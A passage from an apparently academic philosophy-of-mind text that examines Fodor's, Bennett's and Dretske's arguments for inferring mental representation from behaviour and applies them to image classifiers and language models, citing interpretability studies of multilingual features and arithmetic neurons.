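The vending machine is a candidate of the second kind, because it accepts genuine coins, and being a genuine coin is presumably nonnomic, since it depends on who minted the coin and with what authority. Fodor has a good answer to this case. The machine responds to diameter and weight, which is why it also accepts worthless discs. Campbell gives a similar answer on Fodor's behalf about a crumpled-shirt detector that works most of the time. It would detect properties typical of shirts, so it would miss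 untypical shirts and give false alarms for other things with those properties. The fact that something is a shirt therefore wouldn't explain the machine's success.

But the same could be said of Fred. He too misses the occasional shirt, and a good enough painting of one would fool him. If the machine's mistakes show that it was responding to typical properties of shirts all along, why don't Fred's mistakes show the same about him?

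### Explaining Fred without the shirt

Campbell turns this question into his main objection. On Fodor's own account, light with certain nomic properties causes certain states in Fred, and these cause the further state that leads to the ironing. Each of these steps falls under a law. We can therefore explain why Fred ironed the shirt by citing the nomic properties of the light and the states that followed, and there seems to be no need to mention that the thing was a crumpled shirt.

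Fodor anticipated this and replied that we do see shirts and that it is "loopy" to deny it. But Campbell points out that "we see shirts" can mean several things. If it means that light from shirts reaches our eyes, it is obviously true, but it doesn't show that being a shirt explains anything. If it means that we recognise shirts as shirts, it already assumes that we represent them. And if it means that something's being a shirt helps to explain what we do, it is the claim in dispute.

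A better defence appeals to many occasions at once. Fred irons a linen shirt on Monday, a striped cotton one on Tuesday and a silk one on Friday. The nomic properties that set off the process differ each time, but all three shirts are crumpled. If we want to explain why Fred irons crumpled shirts, and not just why he ironed this one, it seems we have to mention that they are crumpled. Campbell replies that either there is a lawful regularity between shirts' being crumpled and Fred's ironing them, in which case the property is nomic, or there isn't, in which case the property doesn't explain the ironing.

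Fodor supports the point with Pylyshyn's example of a road accident. Suppose Fred actually saw a stunt for a Hollywood film and called for help, as he would have for a real crash. The explanation of the call could be the same in both cases: the light caused certain states in him, he concluded that there had been an accident, and he picked up the phone. Whether the accident was real affects whether Fred was right, but not why he called.

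Fodor could accept all this and say that he needs the representation to explain the behaviour, and needs the accident only to make the representation true. I think he should say this, but he would then have to give up the first step of his argument. He and Campbell both understand "selective response" in a demanding sense, in which the thing's having the property has to be part of the explanation of the behaviour. If only the representation explains the behaviour, then neither Fred nor anyone else responds to accidents in this sense.

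In the weaker sense used so far, a selective response is only behaviour that varies reliably with the property. Campbell considers a version of the argument based on this sense, on which Fred's calls for help correlate well with accidents, accidents have no set of nomic properties in common, and the best explanation is that accidents all put him into the same kind of internal state. This argument is more promising, but Campbell has two objections. First, the calls correlate even better with accidents-or-stunts, so we need a reason to say that the state is about accidents in particular. Second, a shared internal state need not be a representation. Many different keys, coins or blows can put a mechanism into the same state, and we don't normally say that the state stands for what they have in common.

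### The paramecium and the sun

Campbell also argues that Fodor's criterion is circular. Paramecia usually retreat from the sun, since it is usually the brightest thing around. Being the sun is presumably a nonnomic property, because the planets would carry on as before if another star with the same mass and radiation output took its place. We could then say that paramecia respond to the sun, and that when they flee from a lamp they have mistaken it for the sun. By Fodor's criterion, they would then have representations. We may want to say instead that they respond only to the light, since the light is enough to explain what they do. But Campbell has just argued that nomic properties are enough to explain what Fred does, too.

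Fodor conceded that he had no strict test for telling the two kinds of response apart. He offered three indications that a creature is responding to a nonnomic property and not just to the nomic properties that go with it:

- The creature says so. Fred says "that's a crumpled shirt", not "that's a patch of light with such-and-such edges".
- The nomic properties present on a given occasion are sufficient for the response but not necessary. Fred's ironing follows shirts through changes of fabric, colour and lighting.
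- Other creatures that meet the same stimulus do not respond in the same way, because the response depends on what the creature knows.

None of the three indications applies to the paramecium. But Campbell asks how we could check that they are reliable. On Fodor's account, responding to a nonnomic property differs from responding to the accompanying nomic ones only in that the last internal state before the behaviour is a representation. To check the indications, we would therefore already have to know which creatures have representations, which is what the criterion was supposed to tell us.

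This objection is strong against the first indication, because a sentence such as "that's a shirt" is itself a representation. It is weaker against the second, because we can test what a creature responds to without assuming anything about representations. For example, we can find out whether paramecia follow the sun or the brightness by dimming the sun with a filter or switching on a lamp at night, and we can test Fred with shirts in the same way. But, as with the pigeons, these tests don't show whether the creature represents the property.

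The third indication does not establish a difference in knowledge. When two creatures, or one creature at two times, respond differently to the same stimulus, something inside them must differ, but it need not be knowledge. Elsewhere in the dissertation, Campbell describes a cheap chess computer that answers the same move differently depending on whether its owner has set it to level 1 or level 2, yet nobody would say that on level 2 it believes it should play better.

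### Are there laws about edible things?

Ecological psychologists who defend Gibson give a different reply, aimed at step 2. It concerns what he called affordances, meaning what a thing offers an animal, such as being edible, climbable or graspable. Fodor and Pylyshyn hold that affordances are usually not projectible. They say there are presumably no laws about how edible things as a class affect the light. At best, things that share an affordance often also share a shape or colour, and the laws are about the shape or colour.

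Gibson's defenders answered that there are laws at the scale of animals and their surroundings, though physics textbooks don't contain them. A property can be real even if a thing has it only in relation to a certain animal. One of their examples is a South African limpet that attacks some predators and flees from others. The limpet's response depends on its size relative to the predator's, so "predator that I can attack" doesn't match any category in biology or physics, yet limpets respond to it in a regular way. Graspability might work similarly. Whether a hand can close on an object depends largely on the ratio w/s, where w is the object's width and s is the span to which the hand can open. Two objects that differ in size, colour and material can have the same ratio for two different hands. If the light reaching the eye varies lawfully with such a ratio, an animal could detect graspability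 without inferring it.

They also complained that the argument rests on notions that philosophers of science have never defined precisely. Nobody has a procedure for deciding which predicates are projectible, and Goodman suggested, roughly, that they are the ones people have successfully projected before.

The ecological psychologists' reply works best for affordances that depend on size and shape. It works badly for edibility, since a poisonous mushroom can reflect the same light as a good one. It doesn't help at all with shirts if being a shirt depends partly on what somebody made the thing for. So the ecological psychologists may well have shown that there are fewer nonnomic properties than Fodor supposed, but not that there are none.

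Even so, their reply reveals an awkward consequence of his criterion. Suppose we credit an animal with representations because it responds to graspable things, and someone later discovers a law about graspability. Under the criterion, we would lose our reason for doing so, although nothing about the animal had changed.

### Fodor's later theory needs laws about shirts

Fodor later raised a problem for step 2. The 1986 argument concludes that Fred has a representation of crumpled shirts, but this leaves open what makes an internal state stand for shirts and not for something else. Fodor's later answer, which Jacob (2020) explains and criticises in *Coping with informational atomism*, is a theory about symbols in a "language of thought", the internal code in which Fodor believed we think. These symbols are written in capitals. According to this theory, HORSE means horse because it is a law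 that horses cause HORSE to occur in people's heads.

Donkeys seen at a distance also cause HORSE to occur, and we want to count those occurrences as mistakes. Fodor therefore added the condition that the donkey connection must depend on the horse connection, but not the reverse. If horses didn't cause HORSE, donkeys wouldn't either, but horses would still cause HORSE even if nobody ever mistook a donkey for one. The symbol means whichever property the other connections depend on.

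On Fodor's theory of content, the symbol SHIRT means shirt only if a law connects the property of being a shirt with occurrences of SHIRT. But his 1986 argument depends on the claim that being a crumpled shirt figures in no laws, so it seems that he can't keep both the argument and the theory.

Jacob thinks that the later theory makes far too many properties nomic. Fodor was prepared to say that being a bachelor and being a Tuesday are nomic properties, which cause BACHELOR and TUESDAY to occur in our heads by natural law. Jacob's counterexample is Xanthippe, who became a widow at the instant Socrates died, however far away she was. No signal can travel that fast, so her becoming a widow wasn't a physical change in her that his death caused, and it is hard to see how being a widow could then cause anything by natural law. Being a bachelor is a legal status of the same kind. Fodor had once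 given a similar example, in which every particle in the universe is an "H-particle" while a certain dime in his pocket is heads up, and a "T-particle" while it is tails up. He could change every particle from one kind to the other by turning over the dime, and clearly no law is about H-particles. Jacob would exempt legal concepts and concepts of days of the week from the theory, and say that we have them through knowing the meanings of words.

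The most promising way to reconcile Fodor's two positions is to distinguish between kinds of law. Fodor held that laws outside basic physics allow exceptions and always hold because of some underlying mechanism. So perhaps there is a law connecting shirts with SHIRT, but its mechanism includes the perceiver's own inferences: light reaches the eye, the perceiver infers that there is a shirt, and SHIRT occurs. The second step of the 1986 argument would then have to say that no law connects shirts with Fred's behaviour *except by way of inference*. This removes the contradiction, but Campbell's charge of circularity applies again, because to decide whether a creature is responding to a property of the relevant kind, we now have to find out whether the mechanism inside it includes inferences.

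### Running the argument on a classifier

Fodor was writing about organisms. What follows applies his argument to a case he did not discuss, the image classifier imagined earlier, which passes every separation test for shirts.

The first four steps apply easily to the classifier. It responds selectively to shirts, at least in the weaker sense, and being a shirt is nonnomic if Fodor is right. The camera's sensor is a transducer, which turns the intensity of light at each point into a number according to a law. The network receives the photograph as a long list x of these numbers, none of which is about shirts, so something has to get from the numbers to the answer "shirt".

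Suppose first that the network reaches its answer by inference. Some states in the middle of the network then serve as premises (there is a collar here, there are two sleeves there), and the final state is the conclusion that the picture shows a shirt. When the network answers "shirt" to a folded towel, it has drawn a false conclusion. It would then belong with Fred rather than with the paramecium. But this argument assumes most of what it concludes. Fodor and Pylyshyn describe inference as deriving consequences from premises by transforming representations, so if we grant that the network makes inferences in this sense, we have already granted that it has representations, and its skill with shirts adds no further support.

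Now suppose instead that the network computes one complicated function of the pixels. It works out a score f(x) for each image x and answers "shirt" if the score is above 0.5. Let F be the property an image has when f(x) is greater than 0.5. F is a property of patterns of light intensity, and we could define it from the network's weights without mentioning shirts. Say we test the network on 100 shirts and 100 other things, and it answers "shirt" to 97 of the shirts and 3 of the others. Its answers then match whether the thing is a shirt in 97 + 97 = 194 of the 200 cases, and match whether the image has F in all 200. So in this case we can carry out the replacement that Campbell described, and the lawful property predicts the answers better than the nonnomic one. Described this way, the network is one large transducer for F, and it differs from a paramecium only in how complicated a pattern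 of light it responds to.

Fodor might object that F isn't a legitimate property, since no science uses it and a network with different weights would respond to a different one. He may be right, but that wouldn't distinguish the network from Fred. Given the state of Fred's brain this morning, some very complicated function presumably also maps the light entering his eyes to whether he fetches the iron. If the existence of such a function showed that the network wasn't making inferences, it would show the same about Fred.

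Fodor's three indications don't decide the matter either, because the classifier can satisfy all of them. It produces the word "shirt", its answers track shirts across changes in fabric and lighting, and a network with different training will respond differently to the same picture. The first indication means very little here, since the engineers chose the word. Campbell describes an altimeter that measures air pressure with a bellows, corrects for temperature with a coil, and gives a fairly accurate reading of altitude. We take the reading to be about altitude because it is accurate, but we don't suppose anything inside the instrument has content.

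Both descriptions of the network can be true, because a machine that makes inferences also computes some function of its input. One network might compute f(x) using states that stand for collars and sleeves, while another might get the same number by adding up thousands of small patterns of light and dark, much as the simulated pigeons did with Monet and Picasso. The two would give the same answer to every photograph, so we could not tell from their answers which of them, if either, was making an inference about shirts.

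## Bennett's argument from one pattern and many mechanisms

Fodor's argument depends on whether the system makes an inference, and the system's answers alone can't settle that. Jonathan Bennett tries to argue from behaviour to belief without looking for an inference. He takes a large class of an animal's actions and asks what they have in common. If all they have in common is that each was a sensible way, given the animal's evidence, to get something it wanted, he thinks we may explain them by its beliefs and desires.

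### The unity condition

According to Bennett, a system has genuine thoughts and wants only if some class of its inputs and outputs meets both of these requirements:

- A single intentional account covers the whole class. There is one kind of goal, G, and on each occasion the system acted as it did because it thought that this was the way to get G.
- No single mechanistic generalisation covers the class.

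He calls this the unity condition, because intentional concepts then unify facts that no mechanistic description unifies. He offers it as a necessary condition and thinks there are probably others.

A thermostat does not meet this condition. We can say that it does what it can to keep the room close to 68 degrees, but we can also say that its switch closes when the switch's temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens when it rises to 70, and explain why without mentioning 68 as a goal. The description of the switch covers everything the thermostat does, and Bennett thinks a single physical account that does this should prevail over the intentional one.

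A chameleon catching a fly looks more promising, because it seems to want the fly and to think that flicking out its tongue is the way to get it. But suppose we discover that one uniform mechanism uses a few quantities, such as the fly's distance and direction, to set how far and which way the tongue goes. Bennett expects thoughtful people to react with "Oh, so that's all it was!" He takes this as evidence that the unity condition fits our ordinary concepts of thinking and wanting.

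His third animal gets food in many ways. Depending on the situation it runs, dodges, climbs, digs, swims or keeps still, and it does so in response to many different sights, smells and sounds. Each episode has its own physical explanation. But Bennett does not find it credible that physiology would reveal anything common to these episodes that they don't also share with behaviour that has nothing to do with food. We don't need to know much about the animal's nervous system to think it unlikely that one mechanism produces both digging at a smell and freezing at a sound. (What matters is whether there is a single mechanism, not whether we know of one, as he had to explain to Davidson.)

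The condition is a matter of degree. Bennett rejects intentional explanation when a single mechanism produces the pattern and welcomes it when thousands do. For many cases in between, he calls it "permissible but not very good".

Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, uses an example to show what the intentional grouping adds. Two observers predict what an animal will do as a predator chases it. One knows roughly what the animal thinks and wants, and can predict only that it will do something that improves its chances of escape. The other, a physiologist who knows the animal's brain almost completely, predicts that it will go towards a certain tree and make climbing movements. Unless that prediction is perfect, the physiologist can't tell whether the animal will get away, because a slightly weaker grip would make it fall.

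A physiologist who could predict perfectly could work out that the animal would get away. For this physiologist, the intentional explanation only adds a way of grouping today's climb with yesterday's lying still under a bush, although the two may have nothing significant in common in the brain. A list of separate mechanistic explanations leaves out this grouping, though that is a much smaller omission than leaving out a cause.

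### Sensory kinds and evidential kinds

To apply the condition, we need to know when a class of behaviour falls under one mechanistic generalisation. Bennett says it does if all the inputs belong to one sensory kind and all the outputs to one motor kind. A sensory kind groups inputs by their intrinsic character, such as a particular smell, or a dark patch in the middle of the visual field. An evidential kind groups them by what they are evidence for. A rustle in the grass, fresh droppings and a whiff of fur belong to different sensory kinds, but to a fox each may be evidence that creeping forward will get it a rabbit. A motor kind groups outputs by the movements involved, and an instrumental kind groups them by their probable result.

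Inputs of the same sensory kind can differ in a few measurable respects, which Bennett calls parameters. For example, a fly ten degrees to the chameleon's left and one twenty degrees to its right differ only in direction, so they count as the same kind of input.

Bennett's simplest example is a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them towards its mouth whenever it detects chemical C in the water. If C usually comes from food, an evidential description fits these occasions quite well, because on each one the creature has evidence that waving its tentacles will get it food. But "whenever it detects C" also fits them all, and this description is lower because it doesn't credit the creature with any thoughts. Bennett's rule is that we should use a concept in stating what an animal believes only if we need that concept to pick out the occasions on which it acts. We can pick out these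 occasions without mentioning food, so we have no reason to say that the creature thinks about food.

Whether inputs belong to one sensory kind depends on the animal's senses, not ours. Suppose an animal reacts whenever another animal nearby is frightened. We may see cowering one time and hear whimpering another, and conclude that the two have only their meaning in common. But if frightened animals always give off a certain smell and the first animal detects it, its inputs do belong to one sensory kind.

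Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, explains how to check for this. We present the suspected stimulus in varying circumstances and see whether the response continues. We may find that a second kind of stimulus also produces the response, then a third, and eventually dozens. As the list grows, we have more reason to replace these separate links with one account. The experiments are like those that separate shirts from hangers, but here we hope to find that no single sensory property controls the response. That conclusion is always provisional. Artistic style also seemed impossible to capture in a sensory description, until Vokey and Tangen's simulated pigeons did so with weighted sums of pixel values.

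The evidential description must also allow for mistakes, because the animal sometimes acts when no food is available. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, therefore says only that each situation in which the animal acts must be significantly similar, given its senses, to situations in which it could get food.

We still have to decide what counts as a mistake. An animal that snaps at flies might sometimes take in a piece of bark of the same size, blown past by the wind. Either it mistakes the bark for a fly, or it correctly thinks that it is getting something small and dark. Bennett suggests looking at the rest of its behaviour. If it has other ways of getting flies to eat, and passes up every other chance to eat bark, then its goal is probably flies, and it was wrong about the bark. We had no such reason to say that the pigeons were mistaken about cancer, and this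 method can't supply one because they did nothing else with tumours.

### What did the monkey want?

The same rule can help us choose between two intentional explanations. When a monkey gives a warning call, it may want its companions to climb a tree, or it may want them to believe that a leopard is nearby. Bennett ranks the second explanation higher because it credits the monkey with a thought about thoughts, not just about movements. He admits that he has no general definition of "higher" and relies on intuition. We should then look for the lowest description that fits all and only the situations in which the monkey calls.

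Suppose a monkey sometimes calls when every other monkey within earshot is already in a tree. It can't then be calling to make them climb. But this doesn't show that it is thinking about their beliefs, because it may just want them to be in a tree, whether that means climbing one or staying where they are.

We need more variety in what the companions do. Bennett imagines that when they hear a call they run, search, freeze, climb or dig, depending on their state and situation, and that whatever each does is appropriate if there is a predator nearby. We could credit the caller with a long list of wants, such as wanting them to run if they are in one condition and search if they are in another. It is simpler to say that the caller wants them to act appropriately to there being a predator nearby. This description contains the whole proposition that there is a predator nearby, and Bennett thinks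 that without language we can't get closer than this to evidence that one animal wants others to believe something.

Even this isn't enough, because all of these responses have the same result, that nobody gets eaten, and the caller may want only that. Bennett therefore replaces the predators with an invented object called a Quark, which the animals can eat, shelter under or use to crack coconuts. If an animal called to announce a Quark, the others would respond with different actions that had no common result. Bennett suspects that no nonhuman animal provides evidence like this, though he finds some observations of chimpanzees suggestive.

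### A creature with only one way of catching flies

The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that if the unity condition is right and we discover a creature with only one way of catching flies, we would have to call an intentional explanation of its behaviour spurious. He evidently thought that would be a mistake.

Bennett replies that the example can be read in two ways. The creature may make one kind of movement in response to one kind of stimulus. Few people would then feel strongly that thought guides the movement, and Bennett would think worse of his theory if it implied that thought did. Or the creature may make one kind of movement in response to a wide variety of clues. That does look like the work of thought, but it also meets the unity condition, because varied inputs are enough to meet it. In 1990 Bennett says this slightly modifies his earlier position in response to Peacocke's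 criticism. His example is an animal that gives the same call whatever kind of evidence it has of a predator.

Bennett says that variety only in the outputs would be "just magic". Suppose the same smell leads an animal sometimes to run, sometimes to climb and sometimes to dig, and it usually gets food, though nothing it senses differs between the occasions. Nothing could explain why it usually did the right thing.

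Peacocke might still point to a creature that catches flies in one simple way but is otherwise intelligent. Bennett can partly allow for this, because he thinks it may be reasonable to explain an animal's fly-catching by beliefs and desires if other parts of its behaviour justify crediting it with them. The unity condition would then be a test of whether the animal has thoughts at all, and would not have to be applied to each habit separately.

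### Joe and the cities he hates

Bennett found a gap in his own argument. In his example, Joe hates about forty cities, each for a different reason. By coincidence, they are exactly the cities he knows that have ward systems. "Joe hates cities with ward systems" is true of all forty, but it doesn't explain why he hates Detroit or give us reason to expect that he will hate the next such city he encounters.

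The many mechanisms inside an animal might likewise make it a food-getter by coincidence. "It does what it thinks will get it food" would then summarise the behaviour we have seen without explaining it. Bennett's test is that a statement explains something only if it could have supported a prediction of it. In 1993 Bennett admitted that he had completely overlooked this problem in his 1976 book, *Linguistic Behaviour*.

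Bennett says we need to explain why the animal has a lot of mechanisms *that make it a food-getter*. Finding one common cause for all the mechanisms doesn't help. If a single bad dream had caused Joe to hate both Chicago and Detroit, we still couldn't predict one hatred from the other. Similarly, if one enormous mutation had given an animal all its food-getting mechanisms at once, we would learn nothing about the rest by seeing some of them at work.

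Evolution gives us some reason to expect that an animal with several food-getting mechanisms has others. Of the mechanisms that appeared in the animal's ancestors, the food-getting ones survived because they got their owners food. We would have the same reason if a designer had put the mechanisms in so that the animal would get food.

The capacity to learn gives us another reason to expect methods that we haven't seen, since an animal that has food as a goal and can learn what works has probably picked up some of them. We can predict from evolution that an animal will use a certain clue if we assume that many of its ancestors met that clue, whereas to predict it from learning we have to assume that the animal itself has met the clue or something from which it could generalise. Bennett concludes that intentionality rests on "the disjunction of learning and evolution", meaning that either is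 enough.

Bennett describes a "frozen" creature to show that evolution is enough without learning. It has a vast number of evolved mechanisms for getting what it wants and uses all kinds of information about its surroundings, but experience never changes the mechanisms. If one of its methods starts to bring pain instead of food, it keeps using it, and it never adds a new one it hits on by chance. A modest number of changes in its surroundings would therefore kill it. He bets that no such animals exist, because he thinks behaviour that complex is very unlikely to evolve unless individuals also evolve some ability to adapt to changes they discover. But if such creatures did exist, we could explain and predict their behaviour by their goals.

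### Applying the condition to a trained network

Bennett says that the unity condition has nothing to do with the difference between animals and artifacts. The text below applies this condition to trained networks, which he did not discuss.

The shirt classifier may meet the requirement of variety, since it gives one answer to a great range of pictures. But a more basic requirement is that the system does something because it wants G and thinks that this will bring G about. Bennett finds no trace of this in an ordinary vending machine, which accepts coins but does nothing to get them. The classifier doesn't seem to act in order to get anything either.

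Imagine instead that an office uses a language model to book meeting rooms. To get a room, the model fills in a form, writes to the receptionist or offers another team a swap, and it finds opportunities in calendars, long emails and passing remarks. "It does whatever it thinks will get the room" covers all of this. We need to know whether some lower-level description does too.

**Do strings of tokens form one sensory kind?** A language model receives text as a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. This doesn't make its inputs a single sensory kind, because a description of the kind has to pick out the relevant occasions. "A list of tokens" also fits every input that has nothing to do with rooms, just as "light reaching the eye" fits everything a fox sees. If the assistant acted whenever the words "meeting room" appeared, it would be like the sea creature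 responding to chemical C. If the relevant messages share no such simple feature, and are alike only in being evidence that some action will get a room, they form an evidential kind.

Some evidence suggests that networks can treat very different token strings alike. Serbian is written in two alphabets, and the two versions of a sentence share no tokens. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many features, to compare which features the two versions activate in Google's Gemma models. The overlap, measured as the number of features active for both sentences divided by the number active for either, averaged 0.58 for the same sentence in the two alphabets and 0.28 for unrelated sentences. In the largest model the figures were 0.65 and about 0.21.

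A simple table converts one Serbian alphabet into the other, so a fairly low-level description might cover both versions. Karne's paraphrases are a better test, since no such table turns a sentence into its paraphrase. A sentence in one alphabet and its paraphrase in the other still scored 0.47. But the experiment used only 30 sets of sentences, and it did not test whether the shared features affect what the model writes.

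Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, found much less sharing. They studied units that respond to one language more than others, and Hindi rewritten in Latin letters activated an almost entirely different set of them. Because they chose units this way, it isn't surprising that many track the script. Karne counted every feature active at the end of the sentence, so both results could be right. Verma and colleagues also found that the models' output depended most on units that stayed the same when the surface form changed.

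A network's inputs can also be of different physical kinds. One part of Whisper, a speech model discussed in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025), takes in a record of sound frequencies, and another part takes in text tokens.

**Is one architecture a single mechanism?** The booking assistant performs the same sequence of multiplications and additions whether it is booking a room or writing a poem, so this sequence isn't the kind of single mechanism that would defeat an intentional explanation. Bennett requires a mechanism that the food-getting episodes have in common and don't share with other behaviour. He also notes that two mechanisms can share most of their matter, so a single set of weights could contain a great many mechanisms.

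The property F, defined earlier as whatever makes the classifier's score exceed 0.5, is a harder case. All and only the images that the classifier calls shirts have F, and we can define it by patterns of light intensity alone. F would count as a sensory kind if Bennett had not limited the respects in which members of one kind can differ to "some small number". Images with F differ in a huge number of respects that affect the score. Without Bennett's limit, a similar function computed from a fox's brain would rule out beliefs in the fox. But he doesn't say how small the number has to be, so some networks will fall in the "so-so" range.

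Arithmetic in language models is a possible example of one pattern with many mechanisms. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced the activity of one part of a network at a time with its activity during a different calculation, and observed how the answer changed. They found many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers, but no general procedure for subtraction. Many of these neurons make the answers that fit their pattern slightly more likely. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, so it raises the likelihood of 158, the correct answer here, along with nearby numbers. In the version of Llama 3 they examined most closely, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5% of the neurons in the layer, were enough to produce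 the right answers.

But a pocket calculator gives the same answers, and one sentence describes them all: given a, a minus sign and b, the output is a − b. The prompts differ only in two numbers, so by Bennett's rule they belong to one sensory kind. He assumes that a link between one sensory kind of input and one motor kind of output corresponds to a single mechanism, but in these networks it corresponds to hundreds. So counting mechanisms can't be the right test. Subtraction gives us no more reason to attribute beliefs to the language model than to the calculator, however many neurons are involved, because the inputs all belong to one sensory kind.

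The arithmetic neurons also bring to mind a problem Bennett leaves unsolved at the end of his 1991 paper. He asks whether an animal has a belief if thousands of interrelated mechanisms together produce the behaviour that leads us to attribute it, and no one item in the animal is responsible for the pattern. He was sometimes strongly inclined to answer "Why not?" If he is right, having a belief is a matter of behaving in a certain complex way, and meeting the unity condition doesn't establish that there is an internal representation.

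Elsewhere Bennett considers a further requirement, that the mechanisms behind a single pattern should tend to overlap physically. The arithmetic networks might partly meet it. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the neurons important for each operation were unique to it, so the rest also mattered for at least one other operation.

**Does training remove the coincidence?** Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error, so mechanisms that help to reduce it tend to survive. This is why the finished network contains so many of them. Nikankin and colleagues found that the arithmetic neurons appeared throughout training and gradually approached their final form, as we would expect if training built up the collection piece by piece.

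Either evolution or learning is enough for Bennett, so we needn't decide which of them training counts as. It resembles evolution because it usually finishes before anyone uses the network, and it resembles learning because a single system changes in response to its own errors. The engineers are not designers in his sense, because they choose how to measure the error but do not themselves put the mechanisms in.

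But training explains only why the mechanisms reduced the error on the training examples, and reducing that error may not be the goal an observer has in mind. Someone who had seen the network trained on shop photographs recognise hundreds of shirts might expect it to recognise shirts off their hangers too, but it mostly failed to. Explanations that appeal to evolution have the same limitation. If nearly every small dark thing that flew past an animal's ancestors was a fly, selection would have favoured snapping at small dark things just as much as snapping at flies. How far the goal of getting a room predicts the booking assistant's behaviour therefore depends on whether training rewarded it for getting things done in many circumstances, or only for writing messages that look like good requests.

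Developers usually fix a language model's weights before they release it. If the receptionist leaves and nobody reads her email any more, the assistant's weights won't change, and it may keep emailing her at the start of every new conversation. In this respect it is much like the frozen creature. By Bennett's reasoning, we can still explain what it does by its goals, as long as its training makes it more than a coincidence that its mechanisms serve those goals.

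Within a single conversation, though, the model can adapt. If the email bounces, the error message becomes part of the model's next input, and the model may fill in the form instead. A frozen creature could do something similar if it had a built-in link from the failure of one method to the use of another. But Bennett doubts that we can usefully describe the delayed effects of earlier inputs with such links. We would need an astronomical number of them, each astronomically complicated, and he thinks the reason for supposing that an animal has cognitive states at all is that they let us avoid this complexity.

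Bennett also uses the word "belief" more strictly than his example of the frozen creature might suggest. In his 1976 book he applied "believes" and "wants" to only some of the systems that act on information to reach goals. The others, he said, "register" things and have goals. The capacity to learn was part of the difference, and Bennett still thought this was right when he described the frozen creature. A model with fixed weights got its mechanisms through training but can no longer learn in that way. Whether it could have beliefs in his stricter sense depends on whether having learned in the past is enough, or whether a system must still be able to learn.

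## Dretske's argument from learning

Bennett counted learning as one of two things that could make it more than a coincidence that an animal's mechanisms serve a goal. Fred Dretske gave learning a larger role in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). He argued that a state inside an animal comes to stand for something when reward or punishment gives the state control over a movement because the state correlates with that thing. If he is right, we might be able to tell from the pigeons' training, though not from their response rates, whether any state inside them stands for cancer.

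### A bird learns to avoid butterflies

Monarch butterflies store a foul-tasting substance from the milkweed they feed on. A bird that eats a monarch soon learns to avoid them. This is one of Dretske's examples, and Lockery and Stich (1989) use it in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* to explain and criticise his account.

Dretske's account starts with indicators, which are states that reliably occur when some other condition holds. An unusually wide fifth ring in a tree trunk indicates vigorous growth in the tree's fifth year, and in a dry region it may also indicate heavy rain that year. So one thing can indicate many others, and no mind is involved. Indication also leaves no room for error. *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig, 1993) explains that Dretske requires the indicated condition to have a probability of one whenever the indicator occurs, given the background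 conditions. A representation can be wrong, so it must be more than an indicator.

Let C be the state of the bird's visual system that occurs when a monarch is in view, F the presence of a foul-tasting butterfly, and M the movement of turning away. Before the bird eats its first monarch, C already indicates F but doesn't cause M. After a few unpleasant meals, C causes M as well. The bird was in many other states during those meals, including some that indicated leaves or sunshine, but C gained control of M because it was the one that indicated F. Dretske says that C now has the *function* of indicating F, and therefore represents F. The metal strip in a thermostat similarly has the function of indicating temperature, but an engineer gave it that function, while C acquired its function through learning.

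Since C now also steers behaviour, Dretske calls it a belief, or at least a "proto-belief". He takes a desire for some result to be the animal's tendency to form such links when a movement produces that result.

### Triggering and structuring causes

Dretske uses "behaviour" to mean a process in which an internal state causes a movement. If an experimenter pushes a rat's paw onto a lever, the paw moves but the rat hasn't done anything. We can therefore ask both what set the process off and why this internal state causes this movement rather than another.

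Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. A triggering cause comes before its effect and is regularly followed by it. A structuring cause makes a triggering cause produce the effect it does. In his example, moving a computer mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. Lockery and Stich imagine a friend whose garage door opens on hot days. The heat bends a metal strip, which closes a circuit and starts the motor. We may understand this mechanism and still wonder why anyone connected a thermostat to a garage door. The reason may have been to cool the house, let the dog out, or play a joke.

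When the bird turns away from a monarch today, the triggering cause is the monarch flying past, and a physiologist could trace its effects from the eye to the muscles. The structuring cause is the bird's earlier meals, in which C coincided with a foul taste. Lockery and Stich reject much of Dretske's account, but they agree that a complete description of the circuitry would not explain why one hungry bird avoids a certain butterfly while another of the same species eats it. A physiologist could add the history of every connection in the bird's brain, but to explain why this connection grew stronger, the physiologist would have to mention butterflies and their taste.

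Ludwig objects that C's representing F can't explain why C came to cause M, because C acquires the function of indicating F only by coming to cause M. The explanation is that C *indicated* F during the meals. One reply is that when we cite what C represents, we point to this earlier fact, but Ludwig asks why we shouldn't then cite that fact directly. He seems to be right that representing F is not itself a cause of the link between C and M. But Dretske can still say that we need a relation between C and the world outside the bird to explain why C causes M, which was his main reason for thinking that neuroscience would not make psychology redundant.

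### Mistakes and inborn reflexes

Viceroy butterflies look like monarchs, but in Dretske's example they taste fine. Suppose the bird learned to avoid monarchs in a place without viceroys and then moves to a place that has them. When it sees a viceroy, C occurs and the bird turns away. C still has the function of indicating foul-tasting butterflies, because it got that function when the bird learned to avoid monarchs, so it misrepresents the viceroy as foul-tasting.

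This works only if C really did indicate foul-tasting butterflies while the bird was learning. Dretske allows indication to depend on local circumstances. In his neighbourhood, a ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door, though it wouldn't in a neighbourhood where animals kept pressing the button. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, imagines a species of bird that lives all across a state, where viceroys are common at one end and gradually become rarer until there are none at the other. Where viceroys are common, C indicates only that a monarch *or* a viceroy is present, so a bird that avoids a viceroy there makes no mistake. Stich sees no principled way to say where along the line mistakes become possible. Slater (1990), in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that Dretske's appeal to learning doesn't secure the possibility of misrepresentation at all.

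Much of this trouble comes from requiring a probability of one, because a single viceroy during the learning period would mean that C never indicated monarchs. Animals can learn from imperfect signs, so Dretske could require only a strong correlation. The boundary would still be vague, but that seems a smaller problem than leaving no room for error.

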